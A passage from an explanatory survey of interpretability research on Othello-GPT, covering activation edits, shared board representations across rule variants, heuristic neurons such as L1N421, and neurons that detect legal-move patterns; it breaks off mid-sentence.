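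In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin reports one such edit that went wrong and others that worked almost perfectly. Baldwin trained a copy of the model on 5 million games and edited single layers with normalised probe directions. After one successful edit, which changed two discs at layer 4, the model gave the newly legal moves the same probability as other legal moves and gave illegal moves almost no probability. Baldwin could even fill an empty square, although unplayed squares were always empty in training.

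Then Baldwin changed A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected any move. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also turned B2 black, and B4 wrongly lost most of its probability. The new prediction was correct for the board decoded by the probes after the edit. Either the model doesn't store the two squares independently, or the probe for A1 uses B2 as evidence, since neighbouring discs often match. Li and colleagues had foreseen the problem and tried penalising changes to other squares, but this didn't clearly reduce their errors.

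Baldwin avoided the overlap by replacing the whole board at once. Baldwin calculated 512 activation values that would produce the probe scores for the desired board, then overwrote the residual stream with them. This erases anything in the stream that the board probes don't read. The model still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though less cleanly than usual. Across roughly 28,000 replacements, the method worked best at layers 4 and 5. After replacements at earlier layers, the model mostly went back to the real board, while replacements at later layers seem to have destroyed information the model needs to work out the moves.

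Baldwin also edited whose turn it was. After an edit at layer 1, the following layers rebuilt the board from the other player's side, with some mistakes. In Baldwin's example, nearly all the predicted moves suited the new player, but two were wrong, probably because of those mistakes. The early layers therefore seem to use the player's identity to compute the board.

### Could the edits create the effect?

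Strong edits may put the model into states that it never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, at a distance of *r*√2 from the origin. The paper reports similar shifts in real networks with three common editing methods.

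Such a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if the unnatural activations switch on a pathway that natural ones never use and that happens to produce the expected output. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples of the misleading case but did not study Othello-GPT.

This seems unlikely to explain the Othello results as a whole. An otherwise unused pathway would have to produce the right legal moves for a thousand boards, and it's hard to see why training would have created one. The results of Nanda's and Baldwin's edits to single layers also agree with those from editing all layers. The worry is more serious for conclusions about how strongly the model relies on a direction, or at which layer. For instance, Lee and colleagues tried ten edit strengths for each square in each test position. If they kept the best result each time, their near-zero error counts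 show only that some strength works for each position, not that one strength works for all.

### One model, two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues use edits to ask what happens when one model has to follow two games. Their framework, MetaOthello, defines a game by its starting board, its rule for legal moves and its rule for updating the board. They compare four games:

| Game | Start | A move is legal if | Effect of a move |
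|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | standard | it flanks a line | all flanked discs flip |
| NoMidFlip | standard | it flanks a line | only the two discs at the ends of the flanked line flip |
| DelFlank | discs spread out | it is next to one of the player's own discs | flanked discs leave the board |
| Iago | standard | it flanks a line | all flanked discs flip |

If a black disc on A4 flanks white discs from B4 to G4, all six flip in Classic. In NoMidFlip, only B4 and G4 flip, and in DelFlank, all six squares become empty. Iago uses Classic's rules with a scrambled vocabulary, so the token that means D3 in Classic may mean G7 in Iago.

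The researchers trained each model on 40 million games, half played under one set of rules and half under another, with no label showing which rules applied. These mixed models predicted moves almost as well as models trained on one set of rules. The researchers then trained a separate board probe for each set of rules on the same mixed model and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the Classic and NoMidFlip probes was about 0.95 in the early and late layers, and the similarity between the Classic and DelFlank probes was about 0.67.

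To test whether these directions were interchangeable, Chawla and colleagues edited boards in one game with probes from the other, adding the vectors at all eight layers. This worked nearly as well as using the game's own probes, even for Classic and DelFlank. So the model largely shares its board between games whose rules differ, and applies the rules separately. But an edit along a direction with a similarity of 0.67 to the correct one still moves two thirds as far in the correct direction, and a strong edit may not need to be accurate. The researchers note that editing all layers "may over-intervene". The result therefore shows that the two sets of directions overlap enough to steer the model, not that they are the same.

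The Classic and Iago probes had a similarity of 0.03, no more than chance, so the model had not reused the same directions for the two games. But when the researchers applied the best single rotation at each layer to one set of probe directions, the similarity rose to 0.98. In a space with so many dimensions, a rotation can partly align even unrelated sets of directions, but random sets reached only 0.68. The two boards therefore have almost exactly the same internal arrangement.

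They then tried a single rotation for all layers, fitted to activations from matching games. They gave the mixed model a Classic game, rotated its residual stream at one layer, and compared the output with the corresponding Iago moves. Rotating at any of the first seven layers gave nearly perfect predictions. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, on a scale where uniform guessing scores 0. The worry about unnatural states probably applies less to this test, since the rotation turns real Classic activations into something close to real Iago ones.

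### Openings that fit both games

Many openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture. If *K*_C moves are legal in Classic and *K*_N in NoMidFlip, the ideal probability of move *m* is

P(Classic) × [*m* legal in Classic]/*K*_C + P(NoMidFlip) × [*m* legal in NoMidFlip]/*K*_N

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose both games are equally likely, Classic allows four moves, NoMidFlip allows five, and three of these are the same. Each shared move should get 22.5%, the Classic-only move 12.5%, and each of the two NoMidFlip-only moves 10%.

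Chawla and colleagues found that the model keeps information about both games' boards and stores the two boards differently mainly on squares where they are likely to disagree. By layer 8, the chance of disagreement on a square explained 95% of the variation in how far apart the two games' directions were for that square. The layer 4 MLP writes most of the information about which game is being played, and it does so on exactly the squares where disagreement is likely. One attention head in layer 5 then passes this information to that layer's MLP.

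To check that this path matters, they pushed it towards one game or the other during ambiguous openings. They looked only at moves legal in exactly one of the two games and measured the share of probability on the Classic ones. It was 0.48 without a push, 0.68 with a push towards Classic, and 0.01 with a push towards NoMidFlip. Pushing the layer's next most important head had no effect. A similar edit at layer 5 made the predictions fit NoMidFlip better while hardly changing how accurately probes could read the NoMidFlip board. It thus changed which game's moves the model predicted, and left the board mostly alone. (They trained each model only once, so another copy might use a different head or layer.)

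Classic and DelFlank share far fewer openings. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the expected number legal in both games is about 19,500 at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A longer sequence that fits both games is therefore almost certainly Classic, and the model gains little from also tracking a DelFlank board. On such sequences, layer-5 probes read the Classic board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the model towards DelFlank at layer 5 had no effect, but the same kind of push at layer 2 made the predicted moves fit DelFlank much better and raised the layer-5 probe accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77%.

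## How Othello-GPT works out what is on each square

Successful edits show that the model uses its internal board, but not how it computes that board. The most detailed attempt to find out is *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues. Their best guess is that the model adds up the results of many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board, but they say they can't rule out that it also learned a single short algorithm.

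Their examples use the letter for the row, as Li and colleagues do, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down a column from the edge of the board to the centre. They also count from 0, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer, and head 0.2 is the third attention head in the first layer.

### Which squares are full

Which squares are full depends only on which tokens have already appeared in the list of moves. In the note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, Lin and colleagues traced this computation using 50 games and found that most of it happens in the first layer.

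For every square except the four in the centre, the model seems to have exactly one neuron that detects when the latest move was played there. L0N1442, for example, fires only when someone has just played B3. Its output pushes the residual stream away from the probe's "B3 is empty" direction. The researchers identified the detectors in one game, where each one's push was more than 100 times the average for neurons in that layer, and then checked them by hand in 20 games. These neurons seem redundant, because the token's own vector already identifies the square and could have pointed away from "empty" by itself. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may store the information twice because it has room.

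Attention heads carry information about earlier moves into the current residual stream. Head 0.2 copies the square of the previous move, and head 0.3 copies the square of the move before that. In one game where B3 is the 30th move, the "B3 is not empty" signal at the 31st comes mainly through head 0.2, from the residual stream at the 30th. The researchers only conjecture that other heads do the same for moves further back. Head 0.6 spreads its attention over the earlier moves of the player who has just moved, and heads 0.0 and 0.7 spread theirs over all of the other player's earlier moves.

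Nanda and colleagues had already reached a similar account by analyzing the model's weights. They took each move's token vector, applied the matrices that a first-layer head uses when it copies information, and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.86, so the heads write something close to "not empty". They also listed five first-layer heads that attend to only one player's moves. Allowing for their numbering from 1, these are the same five that Lin and colleagues describe. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before this attention step and nearly 99% of the time after it.

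Checking whether a token has appeared isn't really a heuristic. The answer is always a definite yes or no, and the same method works for every square, although the model uses a separate neuron for each.

### One neuron's rule

Who owns a disc is much harder to work out. In a second linked note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, Lin and colleagues looked for a square where the probe's reading changed from one layer to the next, and traced the change back to its causes. They chose C4 after the sixth move of one game. After the first layer, the probe gave "mine" and "yours" about equal probability. After the second, it correctly read "yours", meaning that the disc belonged to the player who had just moved. (The researchers write "theirs" for "yours".)

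Since the residual stream is a sum, a part of the model that adds a vector *u* to it contributes *u* · *v* to the score, where *v* is the probe's "C4 is mine" direction. At this move, everything before the second layer contributed −0.07, the second layer's attention +0.19 and its MLP −0.77. The MLP's contribution can be divided among its neurons in the same way, and L1N421 made the largest negative contribution. When this neuron fires, it lowers the "mine" scores for B4, C4 and D4.

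The neuron fired because someone had just played A4. About 60% of its input came from the A4 token, partly through the A4 detector neuron. Most of the rest came from the first layer's attention, which the researchers didn't interpret here.

They then looked at what happened in the other games when someone played A4. L1N421 fired in all but six of the 50 games, and in those six, B4 or C4 was still empty. They concluded that the neuron follows this rule:

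*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both full, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is full, because D4 is a centre square and so is always full. It doesn't check colours either. At this depth the model already has reliable information about which squares are full, but not about who owns them. The table uses the rules of Othello to show when the guess works. "Own" means belonging to the player who plays A4. In the last three rows, A4 must flank a line in another direction to be legal.

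| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Effect on this column | The push towards "yours" is |
|---|---|---|
| opponent's, opponent's, own | B4 and C4 flip | right for all three |
| own, own, own | none | right for all three |
| own, opponent's, own | none | wrong for C4 |
| all opponent's, next square empty | none | wrong for all three |

L1N421 fired in 44 games. In 37 of them (84%), B4 and C4 were both "yours" after the move, so the guess was right about both squares. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares was "mine".

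### How the model checks B4

If B4 is empty, A4 can't flip anything in that column, and L1N421 should stay off. The researchers found a neuron in the first layer, L0N377, that helps with this. It works by a kind of double negative:

1. The A4 token pushes L0N377 on.
2. If someone played B4 earlier, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a strong negative signal from that move, which keeps L0N377 off.
3. If B4 is still empty, no such signal arrives. L0N377 fires and lowers the input to L1N421.

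L0N377 fired in exactly the five games where A4 came before B4. The three heads are also the ones that Nanda and colleagues did not assign to either player's moves, which makes sense because it doesn't matter here who played B4.

The note's figures allow a comparison between the original game, where B4 was full, and one where it was empty:

| Contribution to L1N421's input | B4 full | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
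| Token and position | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| First layer's attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| First layer's MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Second layer's attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the change in the MLP, which contains L0N377. It accounts for about 55% of the drop. But the direct contribution of the first layer's attention accounts for another 43%, and they don't explain that part. L0N377 is therefore probably only one of the ways in which an empty B4 keeps the neuron off. (The two positions also differ in other respects, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with B4.)

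### When the rule is wrong

In the seven games where the rule misfired, nine squares on B4 or C4 should have been "mine". The model eventually got all nine right, but mostly in later layers. If a reading counts as settled once the probe gives it a probability above 80%, one square settled on "mine" after the second layer, five after the fourth and three after the fifth. By comparison, linear probes trained for each layer correctly classify about 95% of all squares after the second layer.

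L1N421 can't be the only cause of these delays. In two cases, the probe already read "yours" after the first layer, before L1N421 had run, so something else also contributed to the wrong reading. The researchers did not trace what corrected the readings in later layers.

Lin and colleagues saw similar changes in different games and at different stages of a game. When they applied a single probe, trained on a late layer, to every layer, the estimated state of a square often rose and fell several times during the first five layers. They argue that one would expect this if the model were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right. But some of the movement may come from a mismatch between the probe and the earlier layers, and a model that used another method of gradual correction could produce the same pattern.

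### How much one rule can establish

The case study shows that Othello-GPT contains at least one heuristic in the full sense. Neuron L1N421 covers a few squares, does not use information that the rules of the game require, and is wrong in a predictable set of cases.

The exact wording of the rule is less certain. The researchers added the conditions on B4 and C4 after seeing the six exceptions, and tested the new version on the same 50 games. Five of the six exceptions concern B4, for which they also found a mechanism. The condition on C4 rests on a single game, and they didn't look for its mechanism. Even if they had fixed the rule in advance, a neuron that deviated from it in 6% of games would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching it in all 50.

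It is much harder to say how important such rules are. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and the A4 token supplied about 60% of the neuron's input. The researchers therefore estimate that the simple link from A4 to C4 explains 20 to 25% of the change, and this is for a single square in a single position. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together supplied another 30% of the MLP's contribution, and both push several squares below A4 towards "yours". This fits the idea of many overlapping rules. But the model has 16,384 MLP neurons, and the researchers leave to future work whether most of the board comes from circuits like this one. They also didn't ablate L1N421 to see whether the final board would become less accurate.

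L1N421 fires whenever A4 is played with B4 and C4 full, whether or not that column is flanked. Later descriptions can overstate how closely the neuron follows the flanking rule. Cao and colleagues, for example, describe it as part of a circuit for that rule, which fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs.

According to the report's summary, the rule does not carry over to shifted positions. L1N421 responds to A4, so the model needs another neuron to make the same inference when a player moves at A5 with B5 and C5 occupied. This is evidence against a single detector that works everywhere on the board, but it does not show whether A5 has its own neuron with a matching rule.

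### Copying colours from earlier moves

Most discs don't change colour on a given turn, so a rule that starts from the latest move can't fully explain how the model works out the board. For the unchanged discs, the model only needs their previous colour. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), which grew out of a bachelor's thesis, Maar proposes that attention carries this information forward.

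Most of the model's attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and their attention weights hardly vary from game to game. Attending to one player's moves is useful because, under the mine/yours coding, a disc's label changes every turn even if nobody flips it. A head has to swap the labels when it looks back an odd number of moves and keep them when the number is even, so a head that attends only to one player's moves can always do one or the other.

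In rough terms, the attention layer then computes a weighted vote for each square:

Σₖ *w*ₖ · *s*ₖ · *c*ₖ

Here *k* is the number of moves back, and *w*ₖ is the weight the heads give to that move. The sign *s*ₖ is +1 if *k* is even and −1 if it is odd, and *c*ₖ is positive if the earlier stream represented the disc as "mine" and negative if it represented it as "yours". Recent moves get more weight, and *c*ₖ is larger if the disc had just flipped, so the vote tends to match the disc's colour after its last flip. The vote can also correct errors because it draws on roughly the last ten moves rather than only the latest board.

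Maar gives an example in which D3 turned black at position 16 in the list of moves. At position 18, the model wrongly read it as white. At position 19, the second layer's attention used the earlier flip to change the reading from "yours" to "mine". That was correct for the board before the latest move, which had flipped D3 again. The same layer's MLP then recorded the new flip and changed the reading back to "yours", mostly through one neuron, L1N1411. Copying an old colour and then updating it in this way may cause some of the ups and downs that Lin and colleagues saw.

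To test the idea, Maar removed everything from the residual stream except its average and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", then ran the attention layers on what was left. Over 64,000 games, ignoring empty squares, a probe read the same colour from this reduced output as from the real one 81.8% of the time. For some combinations of layer, move and square, agreement reached 97%. With only the "flipped" direction, overall agreement was 76.8%. These figures measure agreement with the model's own attention output, not with the true board, and random guessing between the two colours would agree half the time. Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation of what attention does, which seems fair.

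He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found both kinds of step in a smaller model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and MLP layer, then traced features back to the earlier features that activated them. At the eighth move of one game, a feature in the third layer's attention combined information from three places. One head copied the state of a square from two moves earlier and kept its label. Another copied the states of three squares from the previous move and swapped "mine" for "yours". The residual stream at the current move supplied the state of a disc that had just flipped.

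They also traced how the model had detected that flip. Three features in the first layer's attention identified the discs played on the sixth, seventh and eighth moves, which were adjacent on one line, and who had played each. The second layer's MLP acted as an AND gate, marking the middle disc as flipped if all three features were active. This local rule is much like L1N421's, except that it also depends on who played each disc. Because it relies on the moves themselves, it could go wrong if one of the outer discs had since changed colour.

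He et al. say that they derived these circuits from particular inputs and don't claim to understand the model in general. The three main contributors to the attention feature explained only a small part of its activation, and most of the rest came from other features with similar meanings. Still, it is plausible that attention brings forward information computed at earlier positions and MLPs make local changes for the latest move.

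### A theory of flipping that failed

Maar also tried to explain the MLPs' part in full. The neuron L1N1411 appeared to follow an exact flipping rule. Its weights suggested that it fires when someone plays F5, G6 or H7 and flips a diagonal line of discs ending at C2. Maar therefore defined a large set of similar rules, each specifying a square that already belonged to the player who had just moved, a direction, and the number of discs flipped between the move and that square, from one to six. Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if it was clearly more active, on average over 10,000 games, when the rule applied.

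If individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, the neurons for the rules that apply to a move should be enough to flip the right discs. Maar tested this by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages and comparing the discs that a probe then classified as flipped with those in the normal run. The match was no better than when every neuron was replaced, except in later layers, where few neurons were replaced because many counted as following the active rules. Maar had expected the experiment to work, and takes its failure as mild evidence against the theory.

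The result is only mild evidence against the theory, for several reasons, some of which Maar gives. The experiment tested only one family of rules, the threshold for matching neurons to rules was loose, and the code may have had a bug. The neuron L1N421 also wouldn't fit this family, because it ignores colours and fires even when the column isn't flanked. If the model works out the board from many approximate rules that correct each other, then keeping only the neurons that match an exact rule removes most of the corrections, and the experiment should fail. So the result counts mainly against a version of the theory in which each flip has a few dedicated neurons.

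Not every failure to find clean rules is evidence for the bag-of-heuristics theory. If a flip depends on small contributions from hundreds of neurons, none of which has a simple condition, then calling the computation "heuristics" doesn't explain it. There are some signs of this in the early layers. When Singh and colleagues searched automatically for neurons with simple conditions, they found them mostly in the sixth and seventh layers, which deal with legal moves. They describe the earlier layers as building the board in a more distributed way. Their method could have expressed L1N421's rule, which takes only three yes-or-no questions, so neurons that simple may not be typical of the layers that compute the board. They also looked at the four neurons whose firing best matched flips of the square G2, and found that only two marked the disc as now "yours".

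### Is there a better way to do it?

A person following an Othello game keeps a board and updates it after every move. In the comments on the 2024 report, readers discussed whether a transformer could do anything similar, and one explained why it would be difficult.

The rules of Othello determine each board from the previous board and the latest move. A transformer that reads a list of moves in one pass cannot use a single component to work out the flips this way, because that component would need its own outputs from earlier moves as inputs. If the model finishes each board at layer *L*, attention in that layer can read only what earlier layers computed at previous moves, which does not include the finished previous board. That board becomes available in layer *L* + 1, but the current board should already be finished by then.

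The model has only eight layers, so it can't get through a whole game at one board per layer either. It has to work on many moves at once, using partly computed boards. According to the commenter, this means using information that is probably right but not certain. One example is L1N421's signal that a full column next to A4 probably now belongs to whoever played there.

The argument rules out only one procedure, so other general methods might still work. The commenter tried to think of a more systematic algorithm that would fit in the model and didn't come up with much, but admitted to not having thought very hard about it. One alternative, finishing the top half of the board before the bottom half, would waste much of the model's capacity whenever play was confined to one half. Another reader agreed that the model might already be close to the best solution for its design, and guessed that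 a network shown the board directly would learn an exact algorithm, since it wouldn't need to replay the game.

The same commenter questioned whether a rule that works everywhere on the board would be any simpler for a transformer. An MLP has no loop that could apply one rule to each square in turn, so checking for a pattern in 50 places requires neurons for all 50. Separate neurons for separate squares are therefore weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics than they first seem, because a model that had learned a general rule might have them too.

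A third reader took this further by comparing the model to a circuit for adding binary numbers. People add from right to left, carrying as they go, which takes many steps for long numbers. A circuit can do it in a few steps by checking every possible source of a carry at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. Written out in full, this rule is a long list of small checks on particular digits. A short program can generate the whole list, even though someone looking at a single check would see no algorithm.

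Flanking has the same form, in which one of the player's own discs lies somewhere along the line and every square before it holds an opponent's disc. If Othello-GPT's rules were all instances of a few templates, repeated for each square and direction, they would amount to a short algorithm carried out in parallel, and calling them a bag of heuristics would be misleading.

One way to test this is to look for neurons that apply L1N421's rule to A4's counterparts. Othello's starting position is symmetrical, so A4 has one counterpart on each of the other three edges, where the rule would be exactly as useful. Closely matching neurons for all three would favour a template, but Lin and colleagues don't report looking for them. Training doesn't directly push the model towards such regularity, because each neuron's weights change separately and the loss doesn't depend on how briefly the rules can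 be described. Maar's count of neurons per flipping rule also suggests something less regular. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, while some had a great many, especially in later layers. A single template would probably produce a more even spread, though the loose matching may have exaggerated the differences.

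## How Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves

Once Othello-GPT has a board, finding the legal moves takes no guesswork. L1N421 has to guess because it runs before the model knows who owns which discs. Later neurons can check the board for exactly the lines that make a move legal, and many of them come close to doing so. (The studies in this section number layers from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth and layer 7 is the last.)

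### Board patterns

After Black opens with D3, White may play C3 because C3 is empty, D4 is yours and E5 is mine. A *board pattern* is a specific line of discs that makes a move on a particular square legal. C3 has other patterns too, such as D4 and E5 both being yours and F6 being mine.

The 2024 interim report that described L1N421 gives a total of 1,036 board patterns, with 15 to 18 for each square. These numbers follow from the shape of the board. If *k* squares lie beyond the target square in some direction, a line there can flank between 1 and *k* − 1 discs, which makes *k* − 1 patterns. A corner has seven squares beyond it in each of three directions, so it has 3 × 6 = 18. The total of 1,036 includes 19 patterns for each of the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play. Without those, 960 remain:

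| Discs flanked | Patterns | Conditions to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | 3 |
| 2 | 228 | 4 |
| 3 | 180 | 5 |
| 4 | 132 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 7 |
| 6 | 36 | 8 |

A move is legal if the board contains at least one of the patterns for its square. In each pattern, the target square is empty, every flanked disc belongs to the opponent, and the disc at the far end belongs to the player to move.

### Neurons that detect patterns

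Nanda found one such neuron, L5N1393, while studying a single game. He took the game's first 30 moves and changed the 30th, which made C0 an illegal move. He then copied activations, one neuron at a time, from the original run into the altered one. Copying L5N1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in C0's score. When he did the reverse, replacing single neurons' activations in the original run, none of them proved necessary.

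The neuron's input weights suggest that it responds to C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine, a pattern with one flanked disc. Among the 1% of moves on which it fired most strongly, D1 was always yours and E2 was always mine. The black and white discs in this pattern swap colors every turn, which helped give Nanda the idea of training probes relative to the player about to move.

However, the neuron stayed off in many positions that had the pattern, even though nearly all its high activations occurred when the pattern was present. The neuron also slightly raised the score of D1, which makes little sense because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present. Nanda suspected that the description left out some detail.

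The 2024 researchers searched systematically for pattern neurons. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared its firings with the patterns present in 60,000 positions. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the neuron's firings that occurred when the pattern was present and *R* is the share of the pattern's appearances on which the neuron fired. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. All the patterns in a group had to make the same move legal. Without this requirement, a neuron that fired on every move would have been a perfect detector for the group of all patterns.

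Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns, and 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9. If these percentages are out of all 1,036 patterns, they include the centre squares' patterns, which can never occur in a game. Out of the other 960, coverage would be about 81% and 98%.

The researchers then ablated each pattern neuron in positions that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. These are probably percentage points, since 1.5 points spread over 59 other squares is about 0.03 each. The loss is modest but noticeable in a position with ten legal moves, where each should get 10%. One would expect a small effect if several neurons detect the same pattern, or if a second line also makes the move legal.

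### Why the last layer pushes back

In layer 7 the effect reverses. Ablating a pattern neuron there raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons detect that a move is legal and then make it less probable.

The 2024 researchers suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities. Because the training games are random, every legal move should get the same probability. Suppose the earlier layers add up the evidence for each move, giving a score of 10 to a move that two lines make legal and a score of 8 to a move that only one line makes legal. Probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so the first move would be *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second. A last layer that subtracts more from the higher score would correct this.

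Nanda guessed instead that the last layer compensates for missing parts because the model was trained with dropout. In the game described above, the last layer's push against C0 weakened after he changed an earlier neuron. One game isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and both may be partly right.

The smaller model of He and colleagues was trained without dropout. Its last MLP has features with meanings such as "b-3 is legal", which contribute directly to the score of that move. If these features raise the score, as their description suggests, then the last layer of this model promotes legal moves instead of suppressing them. That would favour dropout as the cause of the suppression in the full-size model. But such a small model may need its last layer to find the legal moves, whether or not it was trained with dropout. Retraining the full-size model without dropout and repeating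 the ablations would be a better test.

### Neighbours and clocks

Some of the model's other methods are heuristics in the ordinary sense. The 2024 researchers looked at which moves the model favoured after each layer and found that the scores of legal moves rose gradually while those of illegal moves fell. Among the illegal moves, empty squares next to a disc tended to score higher than those with no disc next to them.

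The researchers suspect that the model uses the cue "this square has an occupied neighbour". Every legal move satisfies this cue, because a flanked disc must lie next to the new one, but many illegal moves satisfy it too. After Black's D3, 59 squares are empty, 14 of them have an occupied neighbour, and only three are legal for White. The cue can therefore rule out most of the board with little computation, but the model needs other rules to pick out the legal moves from the remaining squares.

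The researchers also found neurons, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, that fire according to the move number, largely regardless of which moves the players have made. They call these *clock neurons* and think the neurons help the model predict which squares are likely to be legal at each stage. Corners and edges, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves but become more likely to be legal later.

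A model that worked out legality perfectly from the board would not need such a guess, so clock neurons are some evidence that the model also relies on probabilities. But nobody has shown how these neurons affect the predictions, and the model could use the move number for something else, such as working out whose turn it is.

### Turning neurons into written rules

Singh and colleagues tried to find rule-like neurons automatically by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Training selects the questions that best separate high activations from low ones. At the end of each path, the tree predicts the neuron's average activation over the training positions that followed that path.

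The trees could ask about 320 facts: whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which square the latest move had filled, and which discs it had flipped. They trained on 6,000 games and could ask at most four questions on any path. Take a neuron that detects two patterns on the same diagonal, one that flanks D1 and one that flanks both D1 and E2. Its tree could look like this:

1. Is C0 empty? If not, predict a low activation.
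2. Is D1 yours? If not, predict a low activation.
3. Is E2 yours?
4. If it is, ask whether F3 is mine. If it isn't, ask whether E2 is mine. In either case, predict a high activation for yes and a low one for no.

To turn such a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues divided its endpoints into "on" and "off", at the threshold that left the least variation within the two groups. Each path to an "on" endpoint becomes a list of conditions joined by AND, and the paths are joined by OR. After removing redundant conditions, the example becomes:

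(C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 yours AND F3 mine)

They measured how well each tree fitted its neuron with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*a* − *â*)² / Σ(*a* − *ā*)²

where *a* is the neuron's activation, *â* is the tree's prediction and *ā* is the average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and a tree that always predicted the average would score 0. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees that scored above 0.7. That is about 45% of the layer.

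The trees fitted the neurons' activations better than two simpler methods, a linear model with few inputs and a standard rule-learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues also used the board probes to identify which squares each neuron's input weights read, and the facts used by the trees matched those squares best too. This check matters because squares are correlated in real games, so a tree could predict a neuron's activation from squares that the neuron doesn't read.

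Next, they replaced the well-fitted neurons with their trees, whole layers at a time. They left out layer 7, which simple rules explained poorly. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6. So the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute, even though a score of 0.7 leaves almost a third of the variation unexplained. The experiment doesn't show that trees could replace the whole model, because the rest of it, including the poorly fitted neurons, ran as usual.

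### Removing the neurons for one pattern

A more specific experiment tested whether these neurons promote a move only when the board matches their rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns with a single flanked disc each, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly made one pattern the target and the other the control. They then set to zero every neuron whose rule matched the target, and compared positions that had only the target pattern with positions that had only the control.

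If the rules are right, the move should lose much more probability when the target pattern makes it legal. The last four columns show averages over all 60 squares, and over the 48 outside the central 4×4 block:

| Effect on the move | 60 squares: target | 60 squares: control | 48 squares: target | 48 squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
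| Falls below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% of original probability | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

Outside the central block, the move fell below 1% of its original probability ten times as often with the target pattern as with the control, but the average fall in probability was only twice as large. Every measure showed a larger effect with the target pattern, which would be hard to explain if the neurons responded only to the square and not to a particular line.

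The results also show that the rules are incomplete. Even outside the central block, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting the move. In some of these positions, a third line may also have made the move legal, since they describe excluding only the control pattern. They take the weaker results near the centre as a sign that neurons share more of the computation there.

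Accuracy alone would not have shown most of this. In one example, ablation cut a legal move's score from 8.6 to 4.0, but the move still ranked above the illegal ones, which scored about 2.2. Across all squares, accuracy with the target pattern fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%.

### Rules that need a board

The pattern neurons' rules have conditions such as "D1 is yours", which presuppose a world model, although these neurons are sometimes taken as evidence against one. A rule based on the list of moves would have to cover every sequence that could leave the opponent's disc on D1. The trees fit many of the neurons with no history beyond the latest move and the discs it flipped, which suggests that these neurons mostly depend on the current board. Edits to the whole board support the same reading, since the predicted moves change to suit the new board. Chawla and colleagues' finding that one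 model can largely share a board representation between games with different rules for legal moves also supports it.

Late in the game, Othello-GPT sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues tentatively attribute this to endgame shortcuts. Pattern neurons could also explain it, since a neuron that checks three squares can be right while the model is still wrong about other squares.

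### Can a list of patterns be exact?

Othello's legality rule is a long OR over patterns. A programmer would normally write it as a loop over eight directions, but checking all 960 patterns would give the same answer in every position. A neuron that fires exactly when one of its patterns is present covers only a few cases, like a heuristic, but it is always correct on those cases. A complete set of such neurons would implement the rule exactly.

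It wouldn't even need 960 neurons. Number the squares in one direction from the target 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *x*ᵢ be +1 if square *i* is mine, 0 if it is yours and −1 if it is empty. If the target is empty and square 1 is yours, the line is flanked exactly when

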